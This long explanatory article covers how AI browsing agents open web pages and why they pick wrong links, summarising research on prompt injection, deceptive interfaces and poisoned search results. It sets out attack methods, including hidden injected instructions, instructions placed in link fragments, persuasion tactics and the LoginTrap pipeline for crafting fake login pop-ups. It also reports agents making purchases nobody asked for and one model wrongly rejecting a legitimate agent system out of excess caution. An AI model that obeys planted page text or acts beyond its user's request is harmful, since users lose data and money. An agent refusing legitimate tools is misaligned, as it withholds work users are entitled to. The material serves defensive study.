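# How browsing agents should decide which links and pages to open

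## What happens when an AI agent opens a web page

A browsing agent is an AI model that searches the web, opens pages, clicks and types to carry out a task for its user. Some agents are chatbot features, some are browser extensions, and some are built into their own browsers. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) lists early products including Anthropic's computer-use tools (October 2024), Perplexity's Comet browser (July 2025) and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser (October 2025).

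A person who delegates a task to a browsing agent also lets it choose what to read. Strangers wrote nearly all of the pages it could open. Most of these writers want to inform or sell, but a few want to mislead the agent or take control of it. Opening a page does more than display text, and its effects determine how carefully an agent should choose links.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an office printer's driver, the software that lets a computer run the printer. The agent sends a query to a search engine and gets back a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. It picks a result, which might be the manufacturer's support page or a site that collects drivers and surrounds them with advertisements. It fetches the page and reads it. Then it chooses an operating system from a menu, clicks a download button, or notices that the page covers a different model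 and goes back to the results.

Developers build browsing agents to work in a loop. In *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), the agent performs one action, receives the updated page and chooses the next action, until it judges the task complete or runs out of steps (15 in the paper's experiments). At each step in *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents against an attacker, the agent receives the user's instruction, the page's address, its own previous action, a numbered list of the page's elements and a screenshot. It replies with one of ten types of action, such as clicking element 12 or scrolling down. *ANGLER* confines its agents to a single website. An agent looking for a printer driver can't work under that restriction, because finding the right website is a large part of its task.

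A model's context is all the input it has when it chooses an action. Developers measure context in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Many agents keep earlier pages in the context, and there is a good reason to do so. When Enomoto and colleagues added the previous four steps to the input, every model they tried completed more tasks, though for some the gain was tiny. However, keeping earlier pages also means that a page the agent opened at step three can still influence what it does at step seven.

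### Four forms of the same page

An agent may receive a web page in a different form from the one a person sees. Websites send pages as HTML, a markup language that wraps the visible words in tags for structure and styling. HTML is the most complete form of the page and by far the longest. In an example from Vardanyan, who built a commercial browser agent, a single form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML.

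The same field took only a few lines in the accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. Each entry has a role, a label and a number that the agent can use to refer to it. An example entry from *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, has the number 7, the role "link", the label "HomePage" and a note that the link is clickable and visible.

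Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings and links. Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents*, which announced a service that converts web pages to Markdown on request, is 16,180 tokens long as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown. Markdown is better suited to reading a page than to acting on it, because it has no notation of its own for forms or buttons.

The last form is a screenshot, which is closest to what a person sees. It shows layout and overlapping windows, but models have trouble clicking small targets in it. Vardanyan reports that agents repeatedly failed on calendar widgets with cells 24 pixels wide. Trees have different problems. An unlabeled button may be missing from the tree or meaningless in it, and the tree may not show that a dialog box is covering a button. Many agents therefore get both a tree and a screenshot.

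The best way to represent a page depends on the model. Enomoto and colleagues ran 330 office tasks, such as ordering items and filling in forms, and compared the accessibility tree (about 6,700 tokens per step) with HTML (about 56,700). OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, completed 55.8% of tasks with the tree and 73.3% with HTML. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b completed 46.4% with the tree and 27.6% with HTML. The stronger models seemed to use the layout information in the HTML to avoid clicking on covered elements, while the small one more often tried to click on elements that did not exist. Considerably more capable models have appeared since, so the case for giving agents the full HTML is probably stronger now.

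Reading a page's HTML creates a security risk because the HTML can contain text that doesn't appear in a screenshot, such as white text on a white background or comments that the browser never displays. A user watching the agent may not see everything the model reads.

### A fetch tool and a full browser

Agents also differ in how much software they use to open a page. Some use a simple tool that takes an address and returns text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes one such tool for its Claude models. Claude passes an address to Anthropic's servers, which retrieve the page and add its contents to the context. An average page takes up about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper about 125,000. The tool handles only text and PDF files. It can't click, and it doesn't support pages that a script assembles in the browser, which rules out many modern sites.

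It also can't fetch an address that Claude has made up. The address must already have appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or earlier search results. This rule is meant to stop private data from leaving inside an address, but the software developer Willison (2026) relayed in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it. For the printer task, such a tool could read the manufacturer's page and report a link, but it could not operate the menu.

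Agents at the other end of the range use a full browser that holds the user's logins. When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that the site recognises the user. The agent can therefore act as the user on every site where the user is still logged in. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the Atlas agent worked this way in its logged-in mode, while a logged-out mode withheld existing cookies. OpenAI also barred the agent from downloading files or installing extensions, and made it pause on sensitive sites such as banks until the user was watching. So Atlas could have found the right driver, but the user would have had to download it.

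In July 2026, Stan reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) that Atlas would close on 9 August and that its browsing features would move into the ChatGPT desktop app. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) also mentions a Chrome extension. The design will therefore outlast Atlas, and many other designs fall between the extremes. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven agentic browsers in early 2026. The most restrictive gave the agent limited information about the page in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive let it use the browser much as a person would. The restrictive design is much less useful, and the permissive one, in their view, undermines decades of work on browser security.

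### What an address contains, and who answers it

That earlier security work starts from the web address, or URL. In the printer example, the support page's address might consist of the following parts, joined in this order. Their names vary slightly. MDN's *What is a URL?*, a standard reference for web developers, calls the host the domain, the query the parameters and the fragment the anchor.

| Part | Example | What it does |
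|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Sets the protocol for the exchange |
| Host | `support.printer.example` | Identifies the server that receives the request |
| Path | `/drivers/x200` | Points to a resource on that server |
| Query | `?system=mac` | Passes extra values to the server |
| Fragment | `#downloads` | Marks a spot within the page |

A port number can follow the host, but addresses usually omit it because each scheme has a default. The browser sends the path and query to the server, but not the fragment. In the web's early days, a path corresponded to a real file in a folder on the server. Today, as MDN explains, it is mostly an abstraction that the server manages. The site's owner can put any words in it, so a path that contains "official-driver" is not evidence that the page offers an official driver.

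An agent that opens a search result can end up at a different address from the one listed. A server can answer a request with a redirect, an instruction to request a different address, and browsers normally follow it automatically. Sites use redirects for good reasons, such as when a page has moved, but OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a link can begin at a trusted site and forward the visitor straight to an attacker's.

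The page may also have more than one author. HTML lets a page embed another page in a frame (an "iframe"), and sites use frames for advertisements, videos and payment forms. The driver page might have the manufacturer's text in the middle and a third party's advertisement, with its own download button, down the side.

Browsers deal with this mixture by sorting content according to its origin. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the scheme, host and port of an address. All three have to match, so the `http` and `https` versions of one site count as different origins. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the HTML standard, treats different origins as potentially hostile to each other. If a script on a bank's site tries to inspect the page of a charity on another host, the browser blocks it and raises an error. This same-origin policy is why a person can have a dubious website open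 in one tab and a bank account in the next.

The same-origin policy has limits even for human users. It stops one origin from reading another's data, but Copes stresses in *Browser security boundaries* that it does not stop the request from being sent. It also lets pages embed a good deal of content from other origins. web.dev's *Same origin policy* describes "clickjacking", in which an attacker embeds a genuine site in a frame and lays transparent buttons over it, so that visitors who try to click on the site click the attacker's buttons instead.

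### Prompt injection

These browser rules all govern code. They were not designed for an agent, which reads ordinary sentences and may do what they say. Prompt injection exploits this with text or images placed where an agent will read them and intended to make it follow instructions from someone other than its user.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a company that uses a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line in the CV instructing the model to approve it. The company meant the CV as data, but the model treats part of it as an instruction. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can fix SQL injection at the root by passing user input to the database through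 a separate channel that it never interprets as a command. Language models have no such channel. The model receives the company's instruction and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

Developers try to mark the difference by labelling each piece of text as coming from the system, the user or an outside tool such as a web page, and by training models to give these sources different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the labels register inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation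 about gardening in which they had labelled everything as the user's words, including passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being the user's text, which means that style had overridden the label. In their tests on agents, attacks succeeded more often when the model confused the roles more strongly, which suggests that the confusion matters in practice.

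*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends labels and warnings as useful practice but does not regard them as a hard security boundary. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes OpenAI's judgment that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although the company expects to keep reducing the risk. An agent's designer therefore has to plan for the occasional attack that works.

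### Three things happen at once

When an agent opens a web page, it sends the server the requested address, including any query, and websites commonly log such requests. If an attacker has induced the agent to put private data in the address, the data has leaked before the agent reads the reply. The leak may also go unseen, because loading an embedded image sends a request too. A safeguard therefore has to check the address before the agent sends the request.

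Opening a page also puts a stranger's text into the model's context, alongside the user's instruction. Checking the page's address doesn't protect the model from that text. OpenAI says its own link safeguard is meant to prevent quiet leaks and doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. Protection has to come from scanning the content and training the model to resist it.

Once a page is open, the agent can also press its buttons and fill in its forms, possibly under the user's name. A fake download button can do harm even without prompt injection. If an agent that can read and type across several origins is hijacked, it can carry data between sites that the browser would otherwise keep apart. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found this weakness in several products. The remedy is to limit what the agent can reach and to require the user's approval for consequential steps.

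The printer example shows why one safeguard can't replace another. Suppose the agent opens the manufacturer's real support page, at a public address that contains nothing private. The address check correctly allows it. Below the driver is a customer forum with a comment addressed to AI agents. If the scanner misses the comment and the model follows it, the damage depends on what the agent can do next. An agent using a browser signed in to the user's email could leak far more than one using a fetch tool with no access to private data.

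### Measuring whether a safeguard works

Research on these safeguards often reports three rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that a check flags. Benign task success is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

In an invented test of the printer agent, adding a page scanner cuts the attack success rate from 20% (20 of 100 attacks) to 8% (8 of 100). The scanner flags 15 of 500 harmless pages, a false-positive rate of 3%. Benign task success, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, drops from 80% (160 of 200) to 75% (150 of 200).

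A 3% false-positive rate applies to every page the agent opens, so the chance of a false alarm grows over a task. If a task involves ten harmless pages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. In the example, the agent loses only five points of task success, so it evidently gets around most of these alarms, perhaps by using another page. An agent that stopped to ask the user each time would interrupt about one task in four.

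A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is not very capable. In one comparison on a calendar site, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that attacks on an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 cases (8.7%), but the agent completed the user's task in only 13 of 104. With screenshots added to the accessibility tree, attacks succeeded in 11 of 105 cases and the agent completed the task in 9, though neither change was statistically significant. With counts this small, a two-point difference in attack success between agents does not show that one is safer.

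## Why agents choose the wrong link

An agent looking for a printer driver first chooses among search results, before it has read any of the pages. It chooses again on the page it opens, for instance between the manufacturer's download button and an advertiser's. Researchers have mostly studied these choices separately. In search experiments, they plant a misleading page among the results and check whether the agent's answer repeats its claims, which shows more about which results the agent believes than about which links it opens. In page design experiments, they plant a misleading button or pop-up and record what the agent clicks.

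### Unreliable pages in ordinary search results

An agent can run into bad pages even when nobody is targeting it. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, examined 8,933 top-ranked results for the kinds of queries users type. They classed 380 (4.3%) as content farms or similar sites, with shallow articles, heavy advertising or no verifiable sources. If such sites were spread randomly across results, a list of five would contain at least one about 20% of the time.

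In one study, an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them. In many of these cases, the agent became more willing to accept risky or unverified treatments because it had found anecdotes and low-quality sites. The study also describes a real case in which a developer exposed a private key and lost about $2,500 by using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page.

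For their main experiment, Dong and colleagues wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, misinformation and prompt injection. Each case paired an innocent question with a model-written page meant to produce a particular bad answer. They added this page after five genuine search results, but only in the agent's first search, so that the agent could check the page's claims elsewhere.

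The results depended on both the model and how it searched. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the planted page produced the bad answer in 90.5% of runs when the software searched for the user's question and gave the model the results. The rate was 77.8% when the model could run up to three searches of its own, and 57.4% in a "deep research" setup that split the question into parts and reviewed its progress. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches, at 4.6%. GPT-5 resisted every prompt injection in that setup but remained vulnerable to other risks. Misinformation was the most dangerous category overall, especially when it was hard to verify.

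Agents chose the wrong link partly because they stopped searching too soon. When GPT-4.1-mini could run up to nine searches, the attack success rate was 74.3%. When it had to run all nine, the rate fell to 36.7%.

### Does the top result matter most?

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested how agents respond when the top result of their first search is a convincing false article. They generated 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites so that models could not answer from memory. Adding the one false article cut accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5 and from 48.4% to 16.7% for OpenAI's o3. The agents could have kept searching, but GPT-5 made almost the same number of tool calls with the false article (6.61 per question) as without it (6.45). People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, but they were a small group and worked in only one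 of the four invented worlds.

A page can mislead agents without being the first result, as Dong and colleagues showed by misleading many models with a page in last place. Shah and Ozgur never tried their false article in a lower position, so their result can't show whether position mattered. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied the position directly in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Moving three planted pages between the top, middle and bottom of the results made no statistically significant difference.

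The number of different pages making the same claim mattered much more. The attack succeeded 39% of the time when one page recommended the attacker's product, 55% with two apparently independent pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same page had little effect. However, these agents received the text of most results along with the list, so rank could matter more for an agent that has to decide which pages to open.

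Chen and colleagues also compared 13 fairly recent models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also varied with what the attacker planted:

| Planted material | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A misleading extract for a page with neutral text | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an authority, ranked first | 14.2% |
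| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

These rates are far lower than the losses in *Synthetic Web*, but they don't show that newer models have learned to judge sources. The questions were about the real world, so a model could answer from what it had learned in training. GPT-5.4-mini seems to have done this. It averaged only 1.36 searches per case, and attacks on it succeeded 0.8% of the time.

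It did much worse when Chen and colleagues asked about "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. When three planted pages promoted an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in 16 of 18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but this was partly because it was over-cautious. In a related test with no attack, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw, a real agent system, or its skills in 8 of 10 cases.

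Checking a claim with more searches also gives an agent only limited protection, because the same attacker may have written all the pages that confirm it. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that follow-up searches often dilute a single planted page, but that attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can add one coordinated entry to the results of every query.

### Titles, extracts and clickbait

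Chen and colleagues got the 1.2% figure for misleading extracts by measuring whether the extract changed the agent's recommendation. They did not measure whether it made the agent open the page, which is what headline writers usually want, so the low figure doesn't show that the text under a link hardly matters.

*Stop Clickbait* (2016) defines clickbait as catchy headlines that lure readers into clicking on a link, and attributes its appeal to the "curiosity gap". The headline hints at information but withholds it, so the reader clicks to find out. Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes You CLIC*, trace clickbait to news outlets' dependence on advertising, and found it in nearly half of the Croatian headlines they analysed.

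No published study appears to have tested whether browsing agents open the same page more often under a clickbait headline than under a plain one. The curiosity gap is a theory about human readers and doesn't reliably predict what agents will do. An agent might open a vague headline to find out what it refers to, or skip it because a plainer headline matches the task better.

An earlier conversation may change how many pages an agent opens, and every extra page is another chance to encounter a hostile one. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued an agent out of its stated position on a controversial topic, then gave it unrelated research to do on the web. The agent took 56% longer than in a baseline condition and visited 16.3% more domains. Most of the experiments used a very small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and none varied the text of links, so they don't show why an agent chooses one link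 over another.

### Advertisements and position on the page

Once a page is open, position matters in a different way. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, copied the homepage of an Austrian newspaper, filled it with advertisements and gave agents ten tasks, such as taking out a subscription or summarising the sports news. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The models used the page through Browser Use, an open-source tool that relies mainly on a page's code.

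Several places on the page led to a subscription. In 120 runs, the agents clicked an "Order Now" strip along the bottom of the window 79 times and a "Subscribe" link in the header 40 times. In the remaining run, the agent typed in an address. They never clicked the side banners. When the researchers gave both banners identical content and a proper button, every run that used a banner chose the left one. Nitu and colleagues infer that agents read from top to bottom and left to right, and stop at the first adequate element. The agents also never scrolled more than two screens down.

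This reading order can't be the whole explanation, since the strip at the bottom got about twice as many clicks as the link at the top. The page's code also matters. The agents ignored banners that were only pictures inside a link, but clicked banners that had a real button or a text label in the code. In the printer example, such an agent might ignore a flashing advertisement but could click a plain button labelled "Download driver", even if a third party had put it there.

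The agents also made purchases the user hadn't asked for. One task was to find and enter a prize draw. When entry required a purchase, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought a subscription every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 70% of runs. The researchers had supplied made-up card details.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) includes advertisements that look like ordinary search results among its 16 deceptive designs. An agent that opens the first adequate result is vulnerable to these because advertisers can pay to be listed first.

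### Deceptive buttons and pop-ups

Researchers usually call deceptive interfaces "dark patterns". Site owners and advertisers design them for people, but agents will also meet them on ordinary sites that haven't been hacked. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by consumer protection agencies that found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined.

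*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks involving dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users. Of these tasks, 600 were on generated websites and 100 were on saved copies of real ones. In a typical task, the agent had to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a site that had already ticked the box for premium shipping. The agent could always avoid the dark pattern. Each agent attempted each task ten times.

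On the generated sites, the deceptive interface worked in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, depending on the agent. It worked in 31.0% of attempts by 200 human participants, who received no warning. The paper's headline figures of "over 70%" and 31% are therefore shares of attempts, not of agents or people. When the researchers removed the deceptive element, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so the tasks themselves were easy.

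The gap between people and agents varied a great deal with the type of trick:

| Type | Example | People | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Extra item already in the basket | 54.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Urgency | Countdown timer | 22.7% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
| Misdirection | Confusingly worded choice | 23.3% | 50.9% | 56.3% |
| Social proof | Claim that many people are viewing an item | 17.7% | 88.6% | 60.0% |
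| Obstruction | Pop-up or cancellation hurdle | 44.0% | 95.9% | 85.7% |
| Forced action | Unnecessary account creation | 33.8% | 65.0% | 66.7% |

People were nearly as bad as the agents at noticing extra items in a basket, but much better at ignoring claims about what other shoppers were doing.

Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) where they could turn deceptive interfaces on and off. They ran each of six agents three times on 88 combinations of one task and one deceptive interface. The agents fell for the deception 41% of the time on average, from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern.

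That doesn't mean 41% of the tasks failed, because an agent can fall for a trap and still finish its task. Browser Use fell for the trap in 69.3% of runs but finished the task in two thirds of those. The problem is easy to miss because the user would still get the water bottle they asked for, along with an unwanted warranty. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) point out in *Before Acting, Change the State* that the agent's final click may even be correct. Clicking the checkout button is the right way to buy a bottle, but it has the wrong result if the site has added a warranty to the basket without being asked.

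Several traps together can do more damage than each alone. In one TrickyArena test, Browser Use had to retrieve the first sentence of a news article. It ignored an advertisement asking for political donations when that was the only trap on the page, but clicked "donate now" when the researchers added three pop-ups. The agent was working from the page's code, without screenshots, and kept clicking elements behind open pop-ups.

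An agent also has to understand a pop-up before it can be deceived by it. Ersoy and colleagues redesigned a pop-up that offered a premium subscription, for instance by replacing the text on its buttons with pictures of text. Some agents fell for the new versions less often but completed fewer tasks, probably because they couldn't work out what the buttons did.

Traps built for experiments can be quite realistic. For *SusBench* (2025), researchers inserted deceptive interfaces into live shopping sites, and 25 of 29 human participants believed the sites themselves had put them there.

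Warning agents about deceptive interfaces only partly protects them. When Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of these interfaces to GPT-4o's instructions, the traps worked in 59.6% of attempts, down from 78.5%. Ersoy and colleagues told agents exactly how to avoid a particular trap, yet the agents still fell for it 43.0% of the time. Agents sometimes failed even after spotting the trick. One recognised that a question about sharing personal data was a deceptive double negative, reasoned through it and still chose the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues describe another defence, DUDE, which gives the agent guidance about deception while it works.

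### Are stronger agents easier to deceive?

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to deceptive interfaces. Among the four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL they tested, the interfaces worked on the smallest in 38.5% of attempts and on the largest in 73.7%. When they raised the limit on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning before it acted from 256 tokens to 16,384, the rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2%, but extra reasoning made no difference with o3.

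In one example of reasoning backfiring, Gemini was asked to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to secure a particular model before it sold out. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different fryer. With more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled the message as a possible clue that the product was good and bought that model.

Ersoy and colleagues also found that their most capable agents fell for the most traps. To find out why weaker agents avoided them, they reviewed recordings of 50 runs in which an agent had failed the task and avoided the trap. In most of these, the agent had got stuck in a loop or had failed before it reached the trap. Such failures may also explain part of the Qwen result, since the largest model completed 38.6% of the tasks and the smallest only 11.7%.

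A better measure is the share of runs in which an agent completes the task and avoids the trap. On TrickyArena's single-trap scenarios, Browser Use with GPT-4o did both in 13.6% of runs. In 2026 Yang and colleagues ran the same number of single-trap scenarios using Browser Use with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and no added defence, and it did both in 60.2% of runs. It fell for the trap in 29.5% of runs, compared with 69.3% for the older combination. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two teams ran their tests separately and the Browser Use software may also have improved. Still, the newer agent was both more capable and harder to deceive, contrary to what Cuvin and colleagues' conclusion would predict. It was far from safe, though, since at least one trap worked in 54.4% of runs with two to four traps active at once.

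In Chen and colleagues' search experiments, the larger model in a family was also usually harder to mislead than the smaller one. Attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 20.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Dong and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models tended to resist unreliable results better than other models.

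The effect of reasoning also depends on the trick. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 simulated shoppers, running on six recent models, to an online grocery store. Each shopper chose one product from each of six categories, with reasoning either off or set high. More reasoning made the agents less likely to accept a preselected product, but more likely to follow cues about what other people chose. The companies' flagship models accounted for most of the improvement, and their smaller models for most of the deterioration.

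The claim that stronger agents are easier to deceive is too broad. It fits some agents from 2025, which were good enough to reach the traps but not to avoid them. Newer results suggest that more capable agents are now harder to deceive on balance, though social pressure is a likely exception for smaller models.

### Addresses that a model makes up

An agent can also enter an address itself instead of choosing a link. In the newspaper experiment by Nitu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash once skipped the page's buttons and went directly to the address of the subscription page. This can save a step, but it is risky on the open web. An address invented by a model may look right but belong to a different organisation or use an unregistered domain name. An attacker who guesses which names models tend to produce can register one and wait for agents to arrive.

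None of the experiments described above measured the size of this risk, which differs from how often links and buttons mislead agents. Researchers could measure it by asking models for the addresses of known organisations and looking up who owns each one. A developer can avoid the problem with a rule like the one in Anthropic's fetch tool, which refuses addresses that have not appeared in the conversation. Such a rule does not stop an agent from opening a bad link that a search engine supplies.

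## What a hostile page can do to an agent that reads it

The writer of a hostile page usually wants an agent to change its answer, take an action the user didn't ask for, reveal private data, or download something. Some use prompt injection. Others use ordinary fraud that contains no instructions for AI models, such as a fake shop, which can take money from an agent the same way it does from a person.

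### From the page to the harm

Changing the agent's answer is the attack that takes the fewest steps, because the agent only has to read the page and accept its claims. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security company's report from July 2026, describes a live site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attacker registered a look-alike domain, filled the page's title and metadata with terms people search for, and named the real DeBank as publisher in the metadata. The attacker also hid text near the bottom of the page instructing AI models to treat the site as DeBank's official address and rank it first. An agent that accepted this could send its user to the fake site, where the user might log in.

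A hostile page can cause an unwanted action only if the agent is able to take that action. Zscaler's other example was a site posing as the documentation for a Python library. A developer asks an agent to fix an error, the agent searches for the library, and the attacker's page appears high in the results. Hidden text and metadata on the page present a $3 licence as the way to fix the error. An agent with access to money can pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. The site then displays a fake licence key.

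To steal private data, the attacker usually adds a request that looks like part of the task, such as a login form or an identity check. The agent has the data because the user supplied it or the browser is signed in. The agent fills in the form, and the attacker's server records the contents.

A harmful download does its damage later, when someone runs the file. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a rebuilt scam site on which the user wants the Windows version of a Discord test release. After the agent clicks the download button, the site shows a dialog box with a request to turn off virus protection before installing. An agent that can't save files, as OpenAI's Atlas couldn't, avoids this problem. But in the printer task the user wants a download, so the agent can't treat every download as suspicious.

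### Where the instructions sit

Many planted instructions are in plain view. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed prompt injections that the company had detected on the web. Visible text accounted for 37.8% of the placements, and it was often in a footer that few people read. Another 19.8% were inside HTML attributes, the settings attached to a page's tags, and 16.9% were in text that the page's styling set not to display. Other attackers shrank the text to nothing or moved it far off the screen.

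On some pages, a script assembles the instruction after the page loads, sometimes with a delay so that automated scanners finish before it appears. A script can also draw the words as an image, which an agent may still read through text recognition. One page advertising "military glasses" combined many of these methods in 24 injection attempts.

Hiding injected instructions keeps people from seeing them, but it may make little difference to the model. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) built pairs of fake websites that differed in only one respect. They found no statistically significant difference in how often agents gave away data when the instructions were visible, hidden in the page's code or disguised as a system message.

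### Why a good reputation isn't enough

An attacker doesn't need to own a page to put a prompt injection on it. Forums, shops and code-sharing sites publish text from anyone with an account. A customer's comment in the printer manufacturer's forum comes from the same host as the manufacturer's instructions, so an agent that trusts everything on the site also trusts everyone who posts there. Websites commonly remove scripts from comments, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence, which that filtering would leave in place.

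*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can also use advertisements or third-party widgets to place deceptive content on a harmless page. With HashJack, a technique Unit 42 also lists, the attacker doesn't change the site, but puts instructions in the fragment of a link to a legitimate page, the part after the #. An agent that reads the full address receives these instructions, though the site's owner never does.

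A trusted site can also lead to a hostile one. Zscaler found ten GitHub repositories that linked to pages containing prompt injections. Wu, Liu and colleagues documented a fake branch of the supermarket ALDI that a shopper could reach through the top sponsored listing in a Google search. The listing led to one domain, which redirected to another after about a second.

A site's reputation is still useful evidence about its owner. It can't vouch for every paragraph, advertisement and outgoing link on the site.

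### How planted text persuades

In the injections it found, Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards as social engineering, the kind of manipulation that con artists use on people. Typical examples claimed special authority or presented the instruction as a security update or a compliance test. Technical disguises, such as splitting a command into pieces, were much rarer.

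Wu, Hong and colleagues compared five kinds of persuasion on 500 tasks, each set on a simplified page for shopping, job applications, travel, surveys or email. They ran five agent frameworks, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average.

| Method | Example | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra step in the task | "One final step" before enrolment | 76.0% |
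| Trusted identity | Message apparently from a bank | 75.8% |
| Reward | Bonus for completing the step | 69.8% |
| Social proof | Claim that most users have agreed | 65.2% |
| Urgency | Warning of a frozen account | 62.6% |

Removing words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the trusted-identity pages reduced the average success rate by 14.3%, which suggests that the appearance of authority had an effect on its own. In one case, Agent-E had said it was acting to comply with government regulations. Without the word "government", it objected that it should not disclose personal information. An invented policy can therefore lead an agent to carry out a request it would otherwise refuse.

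However, persuasion accounted for only part of the attack's success. In a smaller test on a course registration form, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time when the page described the extra step as necessary for the course. It still succeeded 55.0% of the time with no persuasive text, so these agents often filled in a field or clicked a button just because it was on the page.

Attacks on GPT-4o agents succeeded more often with some requests than others. The success rate was 80.9% for requests for a permission such as camera access, 72.0% for personal details, 69.9% for a malicious download and 56.4% for sensitive data such as card numbers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents, but newer models show a similar difference between kinds of request.

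### LoginTrap

Many attacks are designed for a particular task. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could steal data without knowing the user's task, the model or the design of the agent. Their attacker copies a real web page and adds a pop-up with a short message, a login button and a close button. The message makes logging in seem necessary to continue, and the login button leads to a fake login page that asks for sensitive information.

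The message has to suit the page because the attacker doesn't know what the user wants there. An automated process therefore writes and tests it:

1. GPT-4o summarises the page and invents a plausible task for it that doesn't involve logging in.
2. It writes several messages that give different reasons to log in.
3. Two test models read the page with each message added. One of them also has a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions.
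4. If both would click the login button, the attacker keeps the message. Otherwise, the process rewrites the most promising failures and tries again.

Guo and colleagues copied 80 pages from travel, service, information, shopping and entertainment sites and took 1,175 ordinary tasks for them from an existing benchmark. The agents received made-up personal data with each task and could take up to five actions. An attack counted as a success only if the agent entered some of that data into the fake login form.

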